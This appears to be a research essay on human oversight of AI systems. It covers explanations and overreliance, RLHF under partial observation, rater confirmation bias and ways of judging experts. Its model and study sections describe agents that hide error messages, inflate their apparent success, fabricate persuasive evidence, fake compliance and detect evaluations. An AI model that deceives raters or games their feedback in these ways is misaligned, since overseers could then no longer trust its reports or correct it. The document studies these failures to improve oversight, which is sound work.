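Fok and Weld's review covers 29 experimental comparisons. In five, the explanation let people verify the system's answer, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer. The two together still did better than either alone in three of these, but they also did so when people saw only the system's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern is consistent with their theory but is a weak test of it.

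*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), one of the five successes, studied how the effort of checking affects people's behaviour. Participants had to choose the real exit of a maze from four possible ones. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

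The first experiment had 340 participants and used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. The researchers counted how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. Without a highlighted route, people did so more often in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Highlighting the route made this less common in the hardest mazes but made no clear difference in the others, though the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes too.

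Their explanation is that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of solving the maze and the risk of accepting the suggestion unchecked. Following a coloured line is far quicker than searching for the exit in a hard maze, but it saves little work in an easy one. Later experiments support this account. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the routes were easier to check than when they were harder, as with lists of directions ("left, up, right"). They also accepted fewer when they could earn more for correct answers.

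The mazes made errors unusually easy to recognise. A route that crosses a wall is obviously wrong, but a coding agent's mistaken account of a bug may contain no such visible error. A highlighted route can also answer only some questions. Fok and Weld point out that an illegal route doesn't prove that a maze has no exit. They also suggest that a system asked which of three exits is nearest should show the shortest route to each. But a person would still have to trust that no shorter routes exist.

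More recent work mostly supports the theory. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. However, the 2026 reviews of Lean statements suggest that people can still check unreliably when they have what they need to check a claim, because experts who had both the original theorem and its translation missed errors.

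Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation describes how the system really reached its answer. Suppose a coding agent finds a bug by trial and error, then writes an explanation that claims it deduced the bug. If the explanation includes an input that crashes the old program but not the new one, the developer can check this by running both. An accurate history of the agent's guesses would be less useful if it left out that input.

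## Judging work that is only partly visible

Raters can check only the parts of a job they can see. When an agent installs software, they may see a log of the installation but not the computer. When a system answers a question about a long report, they may have the whole report but only three minutes to read it. An overseer who sees only some of what a system did or caused has a partial observation of its work and must guess the rest.

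A system's behaviour affects what the rater sees, so training can reward the system for making the rater overestimate its work. In 2024, Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically when this happens.

### True and apparent value

Their model has four parts:

- The true return, G, measures how good a complete run of the system was by the rater's own standards, including everything the rater didn't see.
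- The observation is what the rater sees of the run, such as a log.
- The belief, B, is the probability that the rater gives to each possible run after seeing the observation.
- The apparent return, G_obs, is the average of G over those possible runs, weighted by the rater's belief.

As a formula, for a rater who sees observation o:

G_obs = sum over all possible runs of B(run, given o) × G(run)

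The rater's choice between two logs follows the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to their apparent returns. Standard RLHF treats the choice as if the rater had compared the complete runs. With enough comparisons, it therefore learns G_obs instead of G and trains the system to maximize G_obs.

These raters are better than real ones because they have stable standards and average correctly over everything they think might have happened. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption and expect results in practice to be at least as bad.

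A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent tends to behave would be right on average even without looking at the work. Real raters don't have that knowledge, and training keeps changing the agent's behaviour while they rate it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater overestimates a run if its apparent return is higher than its true return, and underestimates it if the apparent return is lower. Lang and colleagues average each kind of error over all the runs an agent produces, then compare the agent with a reference agent.

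An agent shows deceptive inflation if the rater overestimates it more than they overestimate the reference agent, and its apparent return is also higher than the reference agent's. The name uses a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. It doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive.

An agent shows overjustification if the rater underestimates its return less than the reference agent's, but its true return is lower. Such an agent gives up too much return to inform the rater accurately. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets their adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they have no time to plan.

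The main theorem compares a truly best agent that doesn't look best with a trained agent that looks best but isn't. It states that the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short, because on average

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

The trained agent has a higher apparent return than the best agent but a lower true return. The rater must therefore overestimate the trained agent's return more than the best agent's, or underestimate it less. The first case, combined with the higher apparent return, is called deceptive inflation, and the second, combined with the lower true return, is called overjustification.

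The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that raters choose as the model describes, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the agent with the highest apparent return. It doesn't establish how often that agent falls short of the best one, or by how much. Lang and colleagues show that the problem also affects direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a system on people's choices without a separate reward model.

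### A silent log

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. An agent's log normally shows errors but shows nothing when the work succeeds. The agent can spend 0.1 to suppress an error message, or 0.3 to produce a long demonstration that its work succeeded. The rater sees these costs on the bill, but bills vary for many reasons, so the rater is 60% sure of success whenever the log shows nothing.

If the agent fails and shows the error, it scores 0. If it hides the error, it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, although the true value is −0.1. If it succeeds silently, it scores only 0.6. If it shows off its success, its score rises to 0.7, but the true value falls from 1 to 0.7.

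For an agent that succeeds half the time, the averages are:

| Behaviour | True return | Overestimation | Underestimation | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors, succeeds silently | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Hides errors, succeeds silently | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Shows errors, shows off successes | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Hides errors, shows off successes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |

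Training favours the agent that hides errors and shows off. This agent looks the best of the four, although it is actually the worst. Compared with the agent that does neither, it shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification.

Making the rater more or less sceptical doesn't fix this. Hiding an error raises the agent's score if a silent log makes the rater more than 10% sure of success, and showing off raises it if a silent log makes the rater less than 70% sure. Between those levels, training encourages both. Above 70% it encourages only hiding, and below 10% only showing off. The agent that does neither doesn't get the highest score at any level.

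Lang and colleagues found similar thresholds in two simulated installation tasks. In one, the agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points, failure subtracts 5, and hiding a failure subtracts another 1. A run with a visible failure scores −4. If a log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there (1 point) or hidden a failure (−5 points). This log looks better than one with a visible failure unless the rater is more than 83% sure that the agent hid a failure.

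Extreme suspicion can also teach an agent to take bad risks. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the driver. But a rater who is 90% sure that a log with no CUDA output conceals a failure values that log at −4.4. Trying the installation with full logging averages −2.5, so training teaches the agent to try it just to show the rater that it isn't hiding a failure.

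In the second task, the agent can install an optional package called NumPy. Success scores 5 and failure scores -1. A successful quiet installation leaves no message, so its log is the same as if the agent had skipped the installation. Skipping always looks better to the rater than installing quietly because it carries no risk of a visible error. If the installation has a 50% chance of success and a detailed log lowers the score by 1, training favours skipping the installation when the rater thinks silence means success more than 30% of the time. Otherwise, it favours installing with a detailed log. Training never favours the quiet installation, even though that is the best option by true score.

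### What feedback can't reveal

Trainers who know what raters believe can interpret their ratings better. Suppose the trainers know that a silent log makes the rater 60% sure of success. The rater scores a visible failure at 0 and a silent log at 0.6. If a hidden failure is also worth 0, the trainers can solve 0.6 × (value of success) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 to find that success is worth 1. They can then train the agent on that value instead of the score for the log.

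But sometimes several sets of values fit the ratings equally well. In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had turned off error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 11. Both kinds of success could be worth 11, or one could be worth 1 and the other 21. The rater would make the same choices with either set of values, so more comparisons wouldn't show which set is right.

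Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty "ambiguity". It consists of all the changes to G, apart from adding a constant, that would leave the rater's choices the same. If the learning procedure happens to assign 21 to successes with error messages switched off, the agent will learn to switch them off, even though the trainers knew exactly what the rater believed.

In symbols, the ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ. Here ker B is the set of changes to G that average to zero under the rater's belief for every observation, and im Γ is the set of changes that can come from assigning a reward to each state the system passes through and adding up the rewards.

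This restriction removes the ambiguity in the NumPy task. The states in a run that skips NumPy also occur in runs that the rater can identify from their logs. The trainers can infer the value of skipping from those runs, then use it with the silent log's score to infer the value of a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues tested learning that accounts for the rater's beliefs in four settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour. This method found the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck because ambiguity remained. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. The raters were simulated, and the learning procedure was given their exact beliefs, which no real project would have. But when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about G.

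### When the system says what happened

The 2024 model leaves out systems that tell raters what happened. In the model, what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, not directly on the agent's actions. An agent can affect the log by suppressing an error, but it can't tell the rater that it succeeded. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing when they aren't, which the model doesn't cover.

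In the silent-log example, suppose the agent can add "It worked" without penalty, and this makes the rater 90% sure of success. A failed agent that writes this scores 0.9, compared with 0.5 for hiding the error silently. A successful agent also scores 0.9, which is more than it would score by showing off. The agent therefore stops wasting resources on demonstrations, but the rater now overestimates every failure by 0.9 instead of 0.6.

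The score also stops rewarding success. Before, an agent that hid errors and showed off scored 0.2 more when it succeeded than when it failed. Now it scores 0.9 either way, so if doing the work properly takes any extra effort, training favours an agent that doesn't make that effort.

The equation behind the theorem still holds, because it applies to any difference between a score and the true value. But the rater's beliefs become much harder to model, because trainers would have to know what the rater would conclude from any sentence the system might write.

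### An experiment with hurried raters

Wen and colleagues tested how well people judge systems that argue for their own answers. Besides the programming experiment with ten students, they hired 35 freelancers through Upwork to judge answers about passages of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. The raters saw the passage, a question, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

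The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. They trained another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' replies. They sampled 250 questions for each task. Raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and no rater saw the same question twice.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
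|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With two possible answers, someone guessing at random would be wrong half the time, so the raters in the first row ended up doing worse than chance.

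The raters tried at least as hard as before. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the task, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

The model made up evidence before training too, but what it made up afterward, such as false statistics, was more convincing. Its arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent, whereas one from before training had started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its wrong programs could pass all three to five of the tests a rater wrote, while earlier ones typically failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read, which made raters rely more on those tests.

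When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of task, raters with similar skills, and right-or-wrong verdicts. Their models were also tiny by late-2026 standards, with about 7 billion parameters each.

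### How much of the result survives

According to the critique on ICLR Blogposts, in the reading half of the experiment the reward model was never given the story, and the language model was given only a fragment. About 86–88% of the fragments didn't contain enough to answer the question. When the critics repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The human raters had the whole passage, so they could check a little. The result therefore suggests that persuasiveness learned from a judge that can check nothing also works on hurried people, but it is weak evidence that a normal training project would produce the same effect.

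*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that cutting texts short is common in popular training software and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real raters have no time to check a long article. The raters' lack of time is a fair reason to limit what the reward model sees, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should see only a fragment. A commenter also objected that the original paper had presented its methods as standard practice.

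The critics then tried a newer model, going back to the shortened stories and again hiding the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended partly on the older model or on how the researchers prompted it. However, the critics counted training as reward hacking only if accuracy fell. That definition excludes the effect Wen and colleagues reported, in which a model became more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

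The programming result holds up better. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of it. But one fault, a limit on program length, may have contributed by encouraging the dense code that raters found hard to read.

Later studies of other models give mixed results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test called Marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

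*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied a different behaviour, in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a useless answer. In six publicly available models, the versions trained on preferences faked answers no more often than those trained only to imitate examples. Six models are too few to rule out a modest difference, and a model may fake answers for reasons unrelated to pleasing a rater.

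### Modelling what raters believe

One remedy is to work out what the rater thought had happened and treat the rating as a judgment of that. In an early experiment with a simulated robot, raters watching a video sometimes thought the robot's hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Trainers who know about this mistake can treat the approval as approval of grasping, and avoid rewarding the robot for placing its hand in front of the ball.

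*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising systems that know or can do more than their overseers. The 2024 model unrealistically assumed that raters assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré assume instead that raters think about features, such as whether code works or has a security hole. Their model also covers raters who see all the code but don't understand it well enough to notice the hole.

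Suppose a rater gives 2 points to code that works and would deduct 5 for a security hole. The rater misses the hole in one working program and gives it 2. The trainers know that the rater missed it, but they can't infer from this rating whether the rater likes or dislikes holes. The rater then notices a hole in another working program and gives it −3. The trainers can now infer that the rater deducts 5 points for a hole and lower the first program's score to −3, even though the rater never found its hole.

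To do this, the trainers must know which programs have holes and which holes the rater noticed. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model. One version would identify the features that are present, and an adapted version would identify those a person would notice. The representations must be able to express any values and ratings that the rater's real beliefs allow, without leaving ambiguity, but they don't have to match the rater's concepts exactly.

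The proposal is untested, and Lang and Forré say its most speculative part is making the adapted version miss what people miss. Trainers who used the proposal would depend on an AI model to recognise what the raters didn't. They would still need independent evidence that the model recognises those things correctly, even though they wouldn't be relying on its statements.

### Showing more, or scoring less

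Letting the rater see more is often simpler. In the silent-log example, trainers could stop the agent from suppressing errors and have the computer itself print one line when an installation succeeds. The rater would then score success at 1 and failure at 0, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors or trying to impress the rater.

When giving raters a complete view takes a lot of effort, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few ratings based on complete views with many based on partial views. Liang and colleagues tested hindsight feedback, which adds a simulated outcome to what raters see. But more material helps only if raters can use it. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters had the whole passage or program and still missed the errors.

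Trainers can also choose not to score what the rater can't see, but they have to do this carefully. If they give every silent log a fixed score, the agent will hide errors when that score is above 0.1 and show off when it is below 0.7, just as before. If they drop runs with silent logs from training, they penalise only the failures that the agent shows, so hiding becomes more common.

Both problems arise because the agent can influence whether the rater scores its work. Trainers can avoid this by deciding, before the agent starts, which tasks and qualities the rater will be able to see well enough to score. If nobody will be able to tell whether an installation succeeded, trainers can leave that task out of training, whatever ends up in the log.

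## Checking an answer after seeing it

A rater who has plenty of time and all the relevant material may still judge badly if they read the system's answer first. Suppose a model answers a legal question, and a rater without legal training spends 20 minutes looking up the law before deciding whether the answer is right. The websites they read are independent evidence, because the model didn't write them, but its answer may have influenced what the rater searched for, how they interpreted it and when they stopped. They judged independently only if they would have reached the same conclusion about the law after reading the opposite answer.

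Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Automation bias can make a rater believe an answer, and confirmation bias can then keep their research from changing their mind.

### People with an unreliable assistant

In an encouraging early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022) tested whether people could get good answers from a chatbot that was often wrong. They used a design called sandwiching, which uses a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and the researchers compare the results with the experts' answers.

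Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two collections, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists of exam questions, many of which require specialised knowledge. QuALITY consists of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. They could question the model freely but couldn't search the web.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
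|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

For the stories, participants asked the model to quote the passage that contained the answer, then looked for it in the text. For the exam questions, they asked about each option in a new conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. They still sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

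The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who did far better alone than the others and beat the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers usually can't do. The researchers didn't think their results showed the method would be good enough to oversee more capable systems.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

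In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and offered a less hopeful explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

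A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57% alone. If they accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right 57% of the time, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

This matches the score people got with the model, which they could have reached without spotting a mistake on any question they couldn't already answer.

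The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes under almost any strategy. People also sent about five messages per question, so they usually did more than copy the model's first reply. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on QuALITY, where nobody knew the stories beforehand but everyone could check a quotation against the text. The QuALITY questions are therefore better evidence that people can oversee a model that outperforms people working alone.

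On the exam questions, people who defer to the model whenever they are unsure will catch only errors they could have corrected without it. They will catch fewer errors as models take on harder questions.

### Twenty minutes of research

The extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes a preliminary experiment with 192 people and questions that few of them could answer alone. The model was right 75% of the time when asked directly. People who talked with it scored 69%, and those who first read its arguments for both possible answers scored 73%. The arguments helped in cases where the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

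In the main study, people had more time and could use the web. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. GPT-4 got 36 of the 48 right, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

For each question, a participant went through three steps:

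1. They read the question and estimated how likely each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its argument, and revised their estimate.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received research guidance, a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer.

This set-up is a form of open consultancy, an experimental baseline in which the judge sees the answer the model chose and then decides. In ordinary consultancy, researchers have the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In open consultancy, a judge who always agrees is as accurate as the model, so the baseline is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had beaten open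 consultancy.

Participants answered 73% of the questions correctly with the research guidance and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who copied all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75% and saved about 16 hours of research.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them a little in telling the two apart. Recchia and colleagues found that confidence in wrong answers rose even among participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

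Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among the people who saw GPT-4's answers. This suggests that the answers helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to establish it, and they were not randomly assigned to this group.

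Recchia and colleagues say their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They didn't test debates with several rounds, and the bias may be weaker when answers are easier to evaluate or the judges are experts. The guidance was also poor. Specialists thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

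### Why research can strengthen a wrong belief

Participants' explanations suggest that many went wrong by becoming more confident when their research didn't contradict GPT-4. One who accepted a wrong answer about hearsay evidence wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct.

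Finding no contradiction is more reassuring when the search was more likely to expose an error. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a layperson's search would expose one wrong answer in five. If the search finds nothing wrong, that chance rises only to 79%. If the search would expose four wrong answers in five, it rises to 94%. A rater who knows little about surgery, for example, may not realise how easily their search could miss an error in an answer about it.

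Someone who weighs this evidence correctly will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but their average confidence in wrong answers should fall. In the weak search example, confidence rises to 79% for four wrong answers in five and drops to zero for the fifth, for an average of 63%. In the study, average confidence in the wrong answers rose. There were only 12 wrong answers, so misleading websites about a few of them could explain part of the rise. The rise is also what one would expect if people overestimated how thorough their searches were.

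A wrong answer can also contain many true statements. A legal answer may describe a rule accurately but overlook an exception that applies to the case. A rater who looks up the rule will find the same description on reliable websites, and may count this as support for the conclusion. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants treated support for any of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion.

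A rater can counter this by asking what they would expect to find if the other answer were right, then searching for that. In the preliminary experiment, the arguments for both answers may have helped in the same way, by giving people a reason to take the other answer seriously.

### Accurate verdicts that catch no errors

Deferring to a system that is usually right can be perfectly rational, just as Hardwig argued about experts. But an overseer also has to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Suppose three raters each judge 48 answers, of which 36 are right:

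| Rater | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers to the system | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 | 75% |
| Judges independently and is right three times in four | 27 of 36 | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Accepts answers unless they find a clear error, and finds half of the errors | 36 of 36 | 6 of 12 | 87.5% |

The rater who always defers is as accurate as the one who judges independently, but catches none of the errors. If the system improved until it got 47 of the 48 answers right, the deferring rater's accuracy would rise to 98%, but they would still miss the one error. In training, a rater who approves every answer rewards wrong answers as much as right ones.

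Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a person is overseeing a system. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some experiments still compare only people's accuracy with and without AI help, and don't measure over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a stricter standard, which requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

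An independent judgment is useful even if the overseer doesn't act on it alone. Suppose a person and a system each choose the right one of two answers 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 62.5% of questions, and 90% of the answers they agree on will be right. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. An overseer could accept the answers they agree on and send the rest to an expert. If the person always defers to the system, their agreement adds no information, and the answer is still right only 75% of the time.

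The 90% figure is too high if the person and the system tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both rely on the same inaccurate website.

### Experts as judges

Experts should be harder to mislead because they can compare an answer with what they already know. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well AI systems respond in 5,000 realistic medical conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the answers of the models available in September 2024 by editing them, while answers that physicians wrote without AI help scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outperformed physicians.

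The comparison suggests that physicians' ability to improve a model's answers may not last as models get better. However, it measures the quality of written answers, not whether a physician would notice a dangerous mistake in one. OpenAI also points out that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, including its own, although its scores agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

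Wrong AI suggestions can sway even experienced experts, though experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which made the system seem trustworthy, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

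*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, as they did in the maze experiments.

Experts can also trust an AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave its advice too little weight. An expert who judges independently by ignoring the AI may make worse decisions than one who sometimes defers to it.

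### Judging before seeing the answer

The obvious remedy is to ask people to judge before they see the system's answer. One participant in the study by Bowman and colleagues did something similar, asking the model for facts before asking about the whole question, to avoid being "primed into believing false answers". Asking for a first impression isn't enough, though. Participants in the main study by Recchia and colleagues gave one before they saw GPT-4's answer, but they did all their research afterwards.

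In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. A supposed AI system also assessed each case, and its assessment contradicted the statements in one of the three. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment reached the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

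But most of this advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or change their verdicts. Only 43% of them were right at that point, compared with 34% of the other group after the same step, and the difference could be due to chance. In the other two cases, where the AI was right, 63% of people who saw its assessment first got both verdicts right, compared with 35% of those who judged without it. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, people again judged more accurately before seeing a wrong assessment than after it.

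Experts who judge a case before seeing an AI's answer may stick too closely to their own opinion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They rarely changed their minds, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. Judging first didn't take them any longer, which the researchers hadn't expected.

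Whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own may matter less for the quality of the final decision. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 to help them diagnose difficult cases. Those who worked alone first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, but the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 87%.

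These results conflict less if an overseer keeps the first judgment separate from the final decision. People's first judgments are most useful for finding errors, because the system's answer hasn't influenced them. The final decision can draw on the system's answer and will often be better as a result. If a project keeps only the final decision, it loses most of the benefit of asking people to judge first.

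The person can also influence the system. When physicians worked alone first, they then pasted their diagnoses into the AI along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those diagnoses, but its list still included all three of them in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. A physician might mistake this agreement for a second opinion when the AI had partly repeated their own. To get two independent judgments, an overseer has to record both before either side sees the other's.

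## When a system's account of itself counts as evidence

An overseer who can't judge a claim may still be able to judge whoever made it. Few patients can evaluate a diagnosis, but most can find out whether the doctor is qualified and how earlier patients fared. When checking a claim would take too much effort, an overseer can reasonably judge the AI system instead, as long as the evidence about the system doesn't come from the system itself. Philosophers and political scientists have studied what counts as such evidence for human speakers, and only some of it applies to AI.

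### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman objects that novices can have good reasons to think one expert more reliable than another, even if they can't follow either expert's reasoning. He lists five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
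2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people who know the field, including degrees and other credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. But they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. A language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, so an overseer learns little from getting one.

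An AI system's closest equivalent to a credential is a test score or an outside evaluator's report. Each applies only to one version of the system and certain kinds of task, and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding episodes that OpenAI examined.

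To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by companies. A novice can use this kind of bias to choose between two experts only if one is less biased than the other, but two models trained on ratings may both lean towards whatever raters like.

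Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence about an expert. A novice can judge some of an expert's past answers because they become easy to check later. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows something that others don't. A developer can likewise count how many of an agent's "fixed" bugs came back. The record is weaker evidence about claims that nobody can check, because a system could be accurate where people can discover its errors and inaccurate elsewhere.

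*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that novices who assess the experts instead of the issue will reliably reach a better justified judgment. This is a serious objection to relying on polish or credentials, but a weaker one to relying on a measured track record. Overseers can measure an AI model's track record more easily than a human expert's, because they can ask the same model hundreds of questions with known answers, more than a human expert would agree to answer.

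### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds nothing, like the votes of people who all repeat one newspaper. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out when a second opinion does help:

likelihood ratio from both = ratio from the first × (chance that the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second agrees if it is false)

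Both chances in the brackets assume that the first expert has already made the claim. If the two chances are equal, the second expert adds no evidence, even if the experts sometimes disagree.

Suppose half of all bug fixes work, and a model labels 80% of working fixes and 20% of broken ones "correct". After it labels one fix "correct", the developer checks that fix with a second model, which also labels it "correct".

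| How often the second model agrees with the first | Chance that the fix works |
|---|---|
| No second model | 80% |
| 80% if the fix works, 20% if it doesn't (independent) | 94% |
| 95% if the fix works, 60% if it doesn't | 86% |
| 90% either way | 80% |

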